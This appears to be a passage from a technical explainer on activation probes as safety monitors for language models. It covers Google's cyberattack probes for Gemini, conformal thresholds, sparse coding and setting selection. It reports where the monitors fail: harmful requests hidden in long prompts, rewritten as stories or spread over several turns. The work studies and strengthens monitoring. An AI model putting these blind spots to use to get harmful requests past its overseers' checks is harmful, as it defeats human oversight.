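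Azizian and colleagues also tried to make the pooled probe safer with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a target error rate. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on the unseen task. It accepted 34% on average with the default threshold and 9% with a version of conformal prediction designed for multiple tasks. But the share of correct answers it accepted also fell, from 52% to 24%. The stricter threshold reduced the harm from the probe's poor ranking of answers but didn't improve the ranking itself.

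### Google's probes for Gemini

Length is a confound that a probe's architecture can partly handle. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts that hid a short request among up to a million tokens of code. When a probe averages its scores over all tokens in such a long prompt, a hundred harmful tokens barely change the average. Attention probes learn to give some tokens more weight, but the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones when there are so many of them.

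Taking the highest token score prevents this dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. Their compromise is to compute a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and use the highest average. The overall error in the table weights false alarms on ordinary short prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Probe | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
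|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | No | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest token | No | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 21.9% |
| Attention, highest window | No | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |

The linear probe failed on almost every long attack, but its overall error of 6.2% hides this, much as the 4.3% average hid a failure in the opening example. Training on long prompts worked about as well as the window method but took 22 times as much compute as training on short prompts.

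The window probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. They also sent the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second judgement. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error overlapped.

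### Sparse coding and new combinations of features

Even a probe trained on unlimited data might fail if its form is too simple. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, with only a few concepts active at a time. Directions for different concepts then overlap. A linear probe can learn to cancel the overlaps that occur in training, but a new combination of concepts produces different overlaps.

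Sparse coding instead works out, separately for each activation $x$, which few concepts could have produced it. Given a dictionary $D$ with one column per concept, it solves

$$\min_h \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dh\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where $h$ lists how active each concept is and the second term keeps most entries at zero. A classifier then reads $h$. A sparse autoencoder estimates $h$ in a single pass with a trained encoder, which is much cheaper but ties the estimate to the training data.

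In simulations, the label depended on one concept, and the test set combined concepts in ways absent from the training set. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With the true dictionary, sparse coding's accuracy stayed at about 0.97 even with 10,000 concepts. But the dictionary became harder to learn as the number of concepts grew, and at larger numbers of concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was less accurate than the linear probe.

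The paper's two versions give different reasons why sparse autoencoders do worse. The abstract in the conference proceedings attributes this to the one-pass encoder and reports that solving for each example instead helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's dictionary. The updated full text reports that replacing the encoder this way doesn't close the gap, because the dictionary itself is wrong.

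On Gemma-2-2B activations, sparse coding averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tests were in-distribution, so they show that sparse coding can run on a real model, but not whether it handles new combinations there. It also has to solve an optimization problem for every activation, which removes some of a probe's advantage as a monitor that needs little compute.

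### Choosing settings without undoing the method

All these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of components, and choosing them poorly can cancel the benefit. Suppose a group-robust probe has an 8% error rate in all four groups of the opening example. Its average error on validation data with the original proportions is also 8%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary probe. A researcher who picks the lower average will discard the robust probe or set the penalty close to zero.

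Choosing by worst-group error avoids this but needs enough examples in each group. If a small group has 20 examples, holding out a fifth of the data leaves four for validation, and an error rate of 60% measured on four examples has a standard error of 24 percentage points. Cross-validation tests on all 20 in turn, which reduces the standard error to about 11 points, but that is still too large to compare similar settings.

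Choosing components or settings with labels from the test domain is easier but inflates the score. Yoo and Skapars therefore describe their greedy search as an upper bound. They tested each set of components on held-out examples, but these came from the same dataset as the examples used in the search. Results chosen this way can still be informative when a method fails despite the advantage. Azizian and colleagues' mixture scored below the probe trained on the test task even when they chose the mixture's settings on that task. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar failure for text classifiers whose training labels correlate with the source. Using the shifted test data to decide when to stop training still didn't bring worst-group accuracy near its in-distribution level.

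Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data that differed from both the training and test data. For example, the ordinary validation prompts had nothing to do with coding, while the ordinary test prompts were all about it. They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Selecting the starting point this way reduced overall test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while replacing the linear probe with the best architecture reduced it by 3.9 points. Another starting point often did much better on the test data than the chosen one, which suggests that the validation data didn't represent the new conditions well. They selected the window probe for further experiments after comparing architectures on the test sets, so its reported error of 2.6% may be slightly too low.
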